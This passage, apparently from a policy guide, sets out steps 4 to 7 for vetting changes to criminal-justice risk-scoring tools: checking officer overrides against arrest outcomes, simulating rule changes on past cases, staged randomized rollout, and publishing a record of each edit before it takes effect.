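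4. Check that claim against outcomes. Suppose a probation office rated 2,000 people low risk and officers moved 400 of them up. If 16% of the 400 and 15% of the others had a new arrest, the difference is well within the margin of error of about 4 points, and there is no case for raising anyone's score. Closer supervision might have prevented some arrests, so the office should also look at people whom officers wanted to move up but whose supervisors refused. They stayed under ordinary supervision, though supervisors may have refused the weakest requests. A detention agency would have to compare lenient and strict decision makers instead, and if it releases almost nobody it can't do the check. Researchers have made such comparisons after the fact, but there is little evidence on what happens when an agency must make them before an edit.

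5. Run the proposed rules on last year's cases and count how many recommendations would change, in which direction and for whom. Someone who doesn't manage the staff making the overrides should then approve or refuse the edit. The count is cheap and reliable for a fixed points table. Whether an independent approver would refuse many bad edits is unknown.

6. Introduce the edit in some offices first, chosen at random, and compare both decisions and outcomes with the rest. ICE changed its tool everywhere at once, which made the effect harder to measure. The trial would treat similar people differently for a few months, which may be hard to defend if the edit leads to more detention, and an agency should expect a legal challenge.

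7. Publish a record of the change before it takes effect, with the old and new rules, the reason, the evidence from steps 4 and 5, and the name of the official who approved it. Where secrecy about a factor is justified, the record should still state that the factor changed and how many recommendations changed with it. Publication makes an edit easier to challenge, but it is untested whether that would produce better scoring or just more carefully worded reasons.
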